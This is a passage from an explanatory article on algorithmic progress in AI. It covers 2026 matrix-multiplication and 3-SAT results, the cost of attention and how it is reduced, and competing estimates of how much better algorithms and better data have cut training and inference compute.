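The transformer has spread even further. Its designers built it to turn one sequence into another, as in translation. Ivanov and colleagues note that by 2020 researchers had also applied it to images, speech recognition, symbolic mathematics and the prediction of molecular properties, a chemistry task that no sorting algorithm has made computers better at. AlphaDev itself uses a transformer to represent the programs it is writing.

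A new training method may help some skills more than others, and it doesn't improve an airline's scheduling program or reduce the computing needed to run a finished model. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, so a method that halved the computing needed for this work would have reduced the total by about a quarter.

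## Do the 2026 results on matrix multiplication and 3-SAT speed up AI?

In the autumn of 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced some of the largest asymptotic advances in decades. One concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's running time. Another is an algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem that theorists use to judge how hard other problems are, and it undermined some proofs that attention must require a lot of computation. The algorithms' better growth rates have so far not made models cheaper to train or run, mainly because of constant factors and the time chips spend moving data.

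### From N^3 to N^2.25

The textbook method for multiplying two N-by-N matrices pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. The answer has N^2 entries and each takes N multiplications, for a total of N^3. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), people thought for centuries that this was the fastest possible method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, but found a way to multiply them with seven.

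Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the method also works on blocks. A program can cut each large matrix into quarters and treat the quarters as the entries of a two-by-two matrix. Strassen's formulas then call for seven products of half-sized matrices, and the program handles each of those the same way. In the notation used above for merge sort,

- eight products: T(N) = 8T(N/2) + N^2, which works out to N^3
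- seven products: T(N) = 7T(N/2) + N^2, which works out to N^(log2 7), or about N^2.81

The N^2 term comes from adding and subtracting blocks. It changes the constant factor but not the exponent, so researchers in this field count only multiplications.

Formulas for larger blocks lowered the exponent to about 2.38 by 1990, but by 2024 it had fallen only to about 2.37. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to obtain.

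OpenAI reached an exponent of 2.258 in September 2026 and 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The proof of 9/4 starts from formulas for multiplying polynomials and doesn't give an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives one in Strassen's style, with formulas that multiply v-by-v blocks using r products, where log r ÷ log v can be made as close to 9/4 as desired. Strassen's formulas have v = 2 and r = 7. With v = 16, an exponent of exactly 9/4 would mean 512 products instead of the textbook 4,096. OpenAI proved its bound for complex numbers, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended it to every number system that allows the four basic arithmetic operations. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that combining the same ingredients cannot give a lower exponent.

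On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that any method of multiplying two N×N matrices needs at least N^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions (*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, a 2026 Russian news article). A computer-checked version, written in the proof language Lean, covers methods that never divide, which include the textbook method and Strassen's. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof begins with a network that checks a list for repeated items by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If the exponent were below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into a single network smaller than the known minimum for checking the lists. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anybody could prove an exponent above 2, the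 obvious minimum for an answer with N^2 entries.

With that proof, the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot fall any further, just as comparison sorting cannot be made asymptotically faster. Programmers can still work on constant factors and memory use.

### What a thousandfold saving is worth

The table below gives the number of multiplications for two matrices with N = 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

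| Method | Exponent | Multiplications | Gain over textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion | 6 times |
| Best in 2024 | 2.37 | 3 billion | 330 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

The gain in the last row, N^0.75, equals ten doublings of hardware price-performance, or about 20 years at two years per doubling. But the 2026 papers contributed only a factor of three to that gain. A factor of more than 300 had been available in theory since 1990, but only through methods with the huge constant factors described earlier, and AI developers never used it.

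If the new method takes c × N^2.25 steps, it beats the textbook method only when N^0.75 is larger than c, so the crossover size is c^(4/3). A constant of 1,000 puts the crossover at N = 10,000 and erases the whole gain in the table. A constant of one million puts it at N = 100 million, and a single matrix of that size, at two bytes per number, would fill 20,000 terabytes. The exponent 9/4 is also a limit that algorithms approach. As IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) explains, there is an algorithm for every exponent above 9/4, but each has its own constant, which may grow as the exponent gets closer to the limit. Strassen's method has a much smaller constant, and programmers have made it faster than the textbook method on ordinary processors for matrices a few thousand numbers wide.

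Even a method with no overhead would be limited by the time it takes to move data. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and moves about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory. For N = 10,000, the textbook method needs two trillion operations, counting additions, which take the chip 2 milliseconds at full speed. Moving the two matrices in and the answer out takes at least 0.18 milliseconds, and the chip can do this while it calculates. With a thousandth of the arithmetic, the calculation would take 2 microseconds, but moving the data would still take 0.18 milliseconds, so the whole job would be only about 11 times faster. Matrix multiplication took 60% of the time in Llama 3 8B's training passes, so by Amdahl's law, making it 11 times faster would make the passes 2.2 times faster.

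Strassen-style methods also lose accuracy, because they add unrelated entries together and use later subtractions to separate them. Suppose the first matrix has 0.001 at the top left, 1,000 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and the second is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix unchanged. The top-left entry of the answer should be 0.001, and the textbook method gets this right because it never mixes the two numbers. One of Strassen's seven products begins by adding them. A chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000.001 to 1,000, and the top-left entry comes out as 0. AI developers have moved to 16-bit and shorter numbers to save time and memory, which makes this kind of error worse.

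The design of AI chips also favours the textbook method. Their matrix circuits multiply small blocks and add the products to a running total, in a fixed pattern that keeps thousands of multipliers busy. A Strassen-style program has to do its extra additions outside those circuits and store the intermediate blocks in memory. This added work outweighs a small saving in multiplications.

Faster matrix multiplication gives no gain when a model writes an answer for one user. The model then multiplies each N × N matrix of weights by a single list of numbers. The textbook method does this with N^2 multiplications, using each weight once, and the chip has to fetch all N^2 weights whatever method it uses. Serving many users together combines their lists into a matrix, but usually a narrow one, so faster methods save less than they do on the square matrices in the table.

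### How large must a 3-SAT problem be?

3-SAT is a form of the satisfiability problem described above, in which the formula is a list of clauses with at most three terms each. In the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or not B) and (B or not C), making B true and A false satisfies all three clauses. Trying every combination of true and false values for n variables takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

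Older algorithms were already far better than that. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the record holder in August 2026 was a refined version of a simple procedure from 1998. The procedure goes through the variables in random order. If the clauses force a value, it uses that value, and otherwise it flips a coin. Repeating this enough times to solve the problem takes about 1.307^n steps for n variables, or roughly 400 billion for 100 variables. Each improvement since 2005 has changed the base only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

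In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no 3-SAT algorithm can get the base below some fixed number greater than 1. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that beat every base above 1 on large enough problems. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions exactly and uses only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

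Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n ÷ √(log n)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and 0.84n for a trillion. The older method's exponent, written the same way, is about 0.39n at every size. Even with this favorable constant, the new algorithm would not match the older one until about 2^560 variables.

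The actual constants are much larger. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) compared the main part of the algorithm's computation with that of the best older methods, then tightened the algorithm with help from Anthropic's Claude models.

| Problem | Crossover as published | Crossover after tightening |
|---|---|---|
| As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses | about 2^420 clauses |
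| Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

For sorting, the crossover was around ten items. The smallest number in the table, 2^420, is about 10^126, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Even after tightening, the general crossover still has 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's algorithm does worse in the sparse case, where Majdoddin estimates a crossover of about 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses.

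Further tuning will not close this gap. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's, whatever its constants, can beat existing algorithms on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. A usable algorithm would need a different construction, and nobody knows whether one exists.

A practical 3-SAT algorithm would still do little for AI training, which consists of matrix multiplication, attention and simpler arithmetic. It could help engineers check chip designs, but existing solvers already handle many such problems well. In Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT notes that people solve these problems all the time in practice and that the hypotheses concern the worst case. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams says the result could make computing much more efficient in many areas,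 while Impagliazzo expects almost no one to see immediate consequences. The crossover sizes support Impagliazzo's view, at least for the algorithms found so far.

Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and most of their conclusions need only a small correction. Brunner and colleagues replace it with a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than n but rules out any fixed smaller power, such as n^0.99. For a million variables, n^0.99 is about 871,000, so a problem that would have needed around 2^1,000,000 steps may now need 2^871,000, which is still infeasible in the worst case. The weaker assumption can't support arguments that depend on much finer distinctions, such as whether a task takes N^2 steps or N^1.9, and these include some proofs about attention.

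### Why attention costs N^2

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which makes about 500,000 pairs for a text of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a text of a million. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, because each token passes through the same weights however long the text is.

Attention therefore accounts for little of the arithmetic in short texts and most of it in long ones. In Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 218 million weights, and each weight requires two operations per token. In a text of N tokens, each token attends to an average of N/2 earlier tokens, which takes about 8,192 × N operations per layer. Attention and the weights require equal amounts of arithmetic at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention requires almost 19 times as much as the weights.

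Theorists have tried to show that this growth is unavoidable, using the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns formulas with longer clauses and says that, as the permitted clause length increases, the best possible running time comes arbitrarily close to 2^n. The link to attention is a method for turning a logic problem into a search for pairs:

1. Split the n variables into two halves and list all 2^(n/2) settings of each half.
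2. For every setting, write a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each clause that the setting fails to satisfy by itself.
3. Look for a row from each list such that no clause has a 1 in both. Those two settings together solve the formula.

Each list has N = 2^(n/2) rows, so checking all pairs takes about N^2 = 2^n steps. A search that took N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps, contradicting the strong hypothesis. Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) how to rewrite such a search as an attention calculation. Assuming the hypothesis, even approximating attention takes close to N^2 steps if the numbers in the calculation can be large enough. If they stay small, attention can be approximated in little more than N steps.

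The October algorithms also work for longer clauses of any fixed length, so they refute the strong hypothesis that the N^2 proof assumed. They don't speed up attention, because the proof showed only that a fast method for attention would give a fast method for satisfiability, not the reverse. Brunner and colleagues note that a version of the hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length is still open. The argument based on the search for pairs also works from that version if the rows can be long, so it could still support an N^2 bound for models that describe each token with a long enough list of numbers.

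### Cheaper attention

Developers had already sped up attention before the theoretical results. The most widely used improvement, FlashAttention, reduces memory traffic but not the N^2 growth in computation. A simple attention program calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the whole table of scores to memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. For 100,000 tokens, the table takes 20 gigabytes, and Llama 3 8B would need 1,024 such tables for one pass through the text. FlashAttention processes a small block of the table at a time in the chip's fast internal memory. It keeps a running total and rescales it whenever a larger score appears, so it never has to store the whole table.

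Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention in 2022 and timed it on OpenAI's GPT-2. It performed 75.2 billion operations where the standard program performed 66.6 billion, because it recalculates some attention scores instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. A program that does 13% more arithmetic can thus be almost six times faster, with the same result apart from rounding. Engineers can also add FlashAttention to a finished model without retraining.

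Linear attention does change the growth rate. Without the step that turns scores into weights, attention is a product of three matrices, and as in matrix chain multiplication, the amount of arithmetic depends on which two are multiplied first. The first and last matrices have a row for every token and, in a typical model, 128 columns. The middle one has 128 rows and a column for every token. Starting with the first two produces the N-by-N table of scores, while starting with the last two produces a table of only 128 by 128 and reduces the arithmetic by a factor of N/128, or about 780 for 100,000 tokens. However, this small table has to summarise everything the model has read, and its size stays the same however long the text gets, so details get lost.

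Developers disagree about how much this loss matters. MiniMax built its M1 model, released in June 2025, mostly from linear attention layers, then went back to full attention for M2 that October. MiniMax said the mixed design had matched full attention on standard tests, but larger models did clearly worse on problems that required several connected steps of reasoning. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi Linear model, which has three linear layers for every full one, scored higher than a model with full attention throughout. It also generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. The two companies used different kinds of linear attention, which may explain the disagreement.

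DeepSeek's sparse attention, described above, keeps the individual tokens but reads only the highest-scoring ones. In V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, the main attention step reads 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about 1/62 of the tokens it would otherwise read. DeepSeek reported test scores close to the previous version's, a little lower on some tests and higher on others, and cut its prices by more than half. The risk is that the quick scoring step leaves out a token that turns out to matter.

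Both designs have so far reduced attention's computation only by a constant factor, and the N^2 term remains. One layer in four of Kimi Linear still compares every pair of tokens, so for very long texts its attention needs about a quarter as much computation as full attention, and that amount grows just as fast. DeepSeek's scoring step does much less arithmetic per pair but still processes every pair, which is why it became the bottleneck in the million-token tests described above.

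## How much have better algorithms and data contributed to modern AI?

Researchers estimate how quickly AI software has improved by comparing trained models, because they cannot calculate the compute savings on paper as they can for sorting algorithms. By most estimates, a year of software progress lets developers match an earlier model with a third or less of the training compute. But the estimates vary enormously, and better training data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms.

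### Putting a number on a better method

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as training compute rises. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text:

error = E + A/W^α + B/D^β

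W is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers choose the constants to fit the results of real models. E is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × W × D operations, so more compute allows a larger model, more text or both.

Researchers can measure a better method by how much more compute the old method would need to match it. By this measure, a small drop in error can equal a large increase in compute. Suppose, for simplicity, that the error above the floor is proportional to 1/C^0.1, where C is training compute. Halving that error then takes about 1,000 times as much compute. If a new method lowers it by 13% with no extra compute, the old method would have needed four times the compute to do the same, so the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

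Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a company's new chips perform 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, it spends twice as much on them, and its new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Its effective compute grows ninefold (1.5 × 2 × 3). With the old methods, it would have had to spend six times as much as before to get the same growth.

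### Image recognition since 2012

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made one of the first measurements of algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the network Hinton's group used to win the 2012 image recognition contest. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown used public code to train newer designs and counted the operations each took to reach the same accuracy.

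EfficientNet, from 2019, took 44 times fewer operations to train to AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet itself took in 2012. It used half as many operations on each pass through the training photographs and needed 22 times fewer passes. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, used over twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but 4.3 times fewer in total, because it learned in far fewer passes. Overall, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

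The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. But Hernandez and Brown think their method understates progress, because it measures gains only after some model has reached the target. AlexNet was much more accurate than earlier programs, which might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it. Progress was also faster in translation, where the transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

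Multiplying the 25-fold software gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs gives an estimated 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. Most of the growth in that period came from using more compute.

Retraining old models is slow, so *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) instead used published results from more than a hundred image models. The study fitted a formula relating a model's accuracy to its compute, data and year of publication. Any improvement in newer models over older ones with the same compute and data was counted as algorithmic progress. The study estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which is equivalent to between 1.4-fold and eightfold growth a year.

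Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the accuracy target, much as the gain in sorting depended on the length of the list. The compute needed to label 60% of photographs correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, close to the record at the time, it halved about every 20 days, since an old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach that accuracy. In Epoch AI's summary of the same work, compute and algorithms each contributed about 45% of the progress in image recognition, and larger datasets about 10%.

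### 22,000 times less compute?

Anson Ho and colleagues applied a similar approach to language in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 results for models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. In the scaling law, they replaced W and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of text, each growing by a fixed percentage a year. They fitted these growth rates to the results and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

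From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. This figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, just under 60% of that growth came from using more compute.

The transformer improved performance about as much as using 7 times more compute would have, with an interval of 3 to 46. That is nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate, which is also uncertain. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 2 to 22 months (90% interval), which is an efficiency gain of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

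### Newer estimates

Later estimates use more recent models and harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general ability from its test scores and looks for models that match an earlier one with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line to the models that set records for using the least compute at each level of ability.

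*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. From two families of open models, it estimates how much this length increases with more compute. If that estimate implied that a year's actual increase required 14 times more compute, but developers used only four times more, better software would account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

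| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Fitted scaling law | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fitted formula | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Matching pairs of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Lines through record holders | 20 | 2 to 200 |

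The ranges are all wide, though they are not all of the same kind. MIRI's 20 is an overall judgement. The median of the lines is 16, and their weighted average is 60.

Comparing individual models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two had similar abilities, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

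Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, and his best guess was that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike most estimates in the table, his is meant to cover all of post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and practises solving problems. Ho finds it reassuring that different methods all point to rapid progress, but the methods are not very independent, since several rely on the same estimates of training compute, a figure companies often keep secret.

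One of Ho's examples relies on fewer assumptions. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores on that test rise with compute, the improvement is equivalent to increasing training compute two- to fivefold each year.

### Better developers may also choose different amounts of compute

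The fitted formulas assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that software quality differs between developers, and that a developer decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the formula attributes all of their low error to the text, even though part of it is due to their methods. Software progress then looks slower than it is. If developers with poor methods compensate by using more text, the extra text seems to help very little, and software progress looks faster than it is. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

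Some evidence supports the second case. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37, so halving the part of the error that comes from limited text takes about 6.5 times as much text. Ho and colleagues' fit gave a β of about 0.04, which means the same halving would take 2^25, or about 34 million, times as much. If adding text helps so little, even a slight reduction in error counts as a huge software gain.

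Whitfill tentatively suggests that the estimated growth rate could be nine times too high, which would reduce it from threefold a year to about 13% a year. But the two values of β might differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Ho still accepts that the criticism is potentially devastating. To address the problem, Whitfill would prefer to run experiments that vary the method and the compute separately.

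### Is it mostly the data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If training efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the total gain would be a million-fold, yet both models are transformers with fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that some changes save more compute in larger training runs, and that data has also improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experimental evidence for the first explanation.

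The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's earlier Llama 2 but is far better at mathematics and programming. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from a huge amount of artificial text written to teach those skills. Millidge adds that firms such as Surge AI and Scale AI each have revenues of around $1 billion, largely from selling AI companies questions and worked answers by human experts.

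Gains of this kind can be narrow. Millidge points out that Llama 2 probably contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If developers choose data to suit the tests, the scores will exaggerate general progress. This makes Ho only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because some of what models learn transfers to other tasks.

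Millidge gave no measurements, but proposed training old and new designs on old and new data. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind, *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better model designs gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the total gain.

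Much of the data gain came from choosing text more carefully. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection was drawn from far more of the web, using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

When Patel and Han compared the 2025 design and data together with the 2019 pair, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains from design and data would give 44-fold, so the improvements seem to overlap, although their effects on test scores mostly added up.

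A rate of 1.57 is well below the other estimates, and the experiment was small, with at most 10^19 operations per run. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters more for small models, which have less room for anything useless. They also note that many changes to model design exist to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small runs cannot show. Their choice of tests also affected the result. The 2020 collection, which added scientific papers, legal opinions and program code, did worse than the 2019 one on questions about ordinary English text.

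Better training data may explain the recent estimates based on test scores, but hardly the threefold rate before 2023 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that their estimate was based on how well models predict fixed collections of text, and that better data improves those predictions only slightly. Better data can raise scores on mathematics tests by much more.

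The line between data and algorithms is also unclear. A commenter on Byrnes' article argues that artificial data should count as algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm produces it. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games against itself.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, raises a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. That apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT first. Distillation can reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available.

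### Reasoning models

The biggest recent change in method came in post-training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained to solve problems in many written steps before answering. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o, the model OpenAI seems to have built it from.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning models in terms of pretraining compute. Ho and Arden Berg plotted how the scores of OpenAI's earlier models rose with pretraining compute, then used that trend to estimate how much a model like GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Similar comparisons on mathematics tests, and between two of Anthropic's models, gave gains of around tenfold, though individual results ranged from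 1 to 100 times. Ho's best guess is that a whole year of software progress also gives a tenfold gain.

Part of the gain comes from techniques that raise the cost of running a model, which training compute doesn't include. Anthropic's model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking, and every extra token costs money. For that model, the additional training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Mathematics and programming gained most, probably because a computer can check the answers, which makes practice easier to automate. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing, and about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed no improvement.

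### The price of an answer

Running a finished model has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to late 2025. For the cheapest models at each score level, the price fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from sellers cutting their margins. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which sell for little more than the cost of computing because any company can run them. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year. Among all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores on the science test but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

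This threefold gain happens to match the 2024 estimate for training, but the two figures measure different things. Byrnes thinks most of the gain comes from distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that large models keep improving, so a small model that learns from this year's best can match a bigger one that learned from last year's.

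Users' bills have not necessarily fallen. Over the same period, the cost of running a typical new model on the tests stayed level or rose, because developers made their models larger and had them write more before answering.

### Under tenfold since 2018

Byrnes doubts that the core methods of training have improved much. He estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, a 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

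The estimate of ten is the product of three rough figures. Mixture-of-experts layers account for a factor of two or three. Five smaller changes tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* together account for a factor of less than 1.5, and Byrnes allows another factor of two for everything the paper left out. He counts better data, reasoning training, and techniques for handling long texts separately.

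The allowance for omissions may be too small. One commenter listed 15 further techniques in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and thought that Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights, gave a twofold gain by itself. Byrnes originally guessed three to five and raised his figure after comments like these. But adding up the gains claimed for each technique would overstate the total. In the tests behind his estimate, removing the smaller changes one at a time did more damage than removing them all at once, because each set of components worked best together.

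### Counting the same gain twice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were making training about four times more efficient each year. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress in earlier years. Byrnes suspects the figure also includes gains that others count as hardware improvements.

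Suppose a company doubles its number of chips. The chips now spend more time waiting for data from one another, and their utilisation falls from 60% of peak speed to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the communication software and bring utilisation back to 60%. The company now has twice as much effective compute as it started with. Counting the chips as a doubling and the rewrite as a further 1.5-fold gain would wrongly give three times as much, because the rewrite only made up for a loss that the new chips had caused.

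New number formats can also lead people to count the same gain twice. If a chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, its rated speed already includes the doubling. Researchers still have to find a way to train with 8-bit numbers without losing accuracy, and they may well list their solution as a twofold software gain. Doubling the speed takes both the chip and the method, so multiplying the two gains gives a fourfold speedup when the actual one is twofold.

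A good deal of engineering seems to go into maintaining chip utilisation rather than raising it. A commenter on Byrnes' article collected utilisation figures for large training runs: 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for a Google model in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's largest models in 2024 and 2025. Developers were using thousands of chips by then, so keeping utilisation level was an achievement, but it did not increase the work each chip did.

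Counting operations, as Hernandez and Brown did, avoids the problem but misses savings from moving less data, such as FlashAttention's. Counting dollars includes every saving but doesn't show where it came from. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to reach one level of accuracy in image recognition fell tenfold over four years. In a public contest with the same target, training costs fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, as entrants combined better methods with better chips, lower rental prices and higher utilisation.

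### From $43,000 to $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips, which took a week and cost about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later wrote nanochat, a program that trains a model to score as well as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100s and costs $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests how the total might break down, and the last column below converts his figures into yearly rates.

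| Source of the saving | Factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 1.26 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All together | 600 | 2.49 |

Of Byrnes's figures, only the total is a measurement. He took the hardware figure from a trend of 30% a year and chose the others to show that his account could explain the rest. If hardware improved at the 49% a year given earlier for AI chips, it would account for a factor of 16, leaving about 37 for everything else instead of 100. But his factor of 5 for learning methods agrees well with the 3.7-fold gain over six years that Patel and Han found in their experiment, which also covered the period since GPT-2.

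In Byrnes' breakdown, better methods and data together reduce the compute needed to train a GPT-2-level model 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year and far below Ho's best guess of 10-fold. The gap with Ho's guess may be partly because GPT-2's abilities are now a very easy target. In image recognition, easy targets gave much lower rates of improvement than hard ones. Ho's guess also includes gains from reasoning training, while neither of the two lower estimates does.

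## Has AI had an improvement that grows with scale, as sorting did?

Merge sort's advantage over an N^2 method grows with the length of the list. If some AI methods also have an advantage that grows with scale, companies that keep training larger models will measure rapid software progress even when they find few new methods, and experiments at the scale of GPT-2 will show much less. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They attribute most of the gain they could account for in language models between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

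### From LSTMs to transformers

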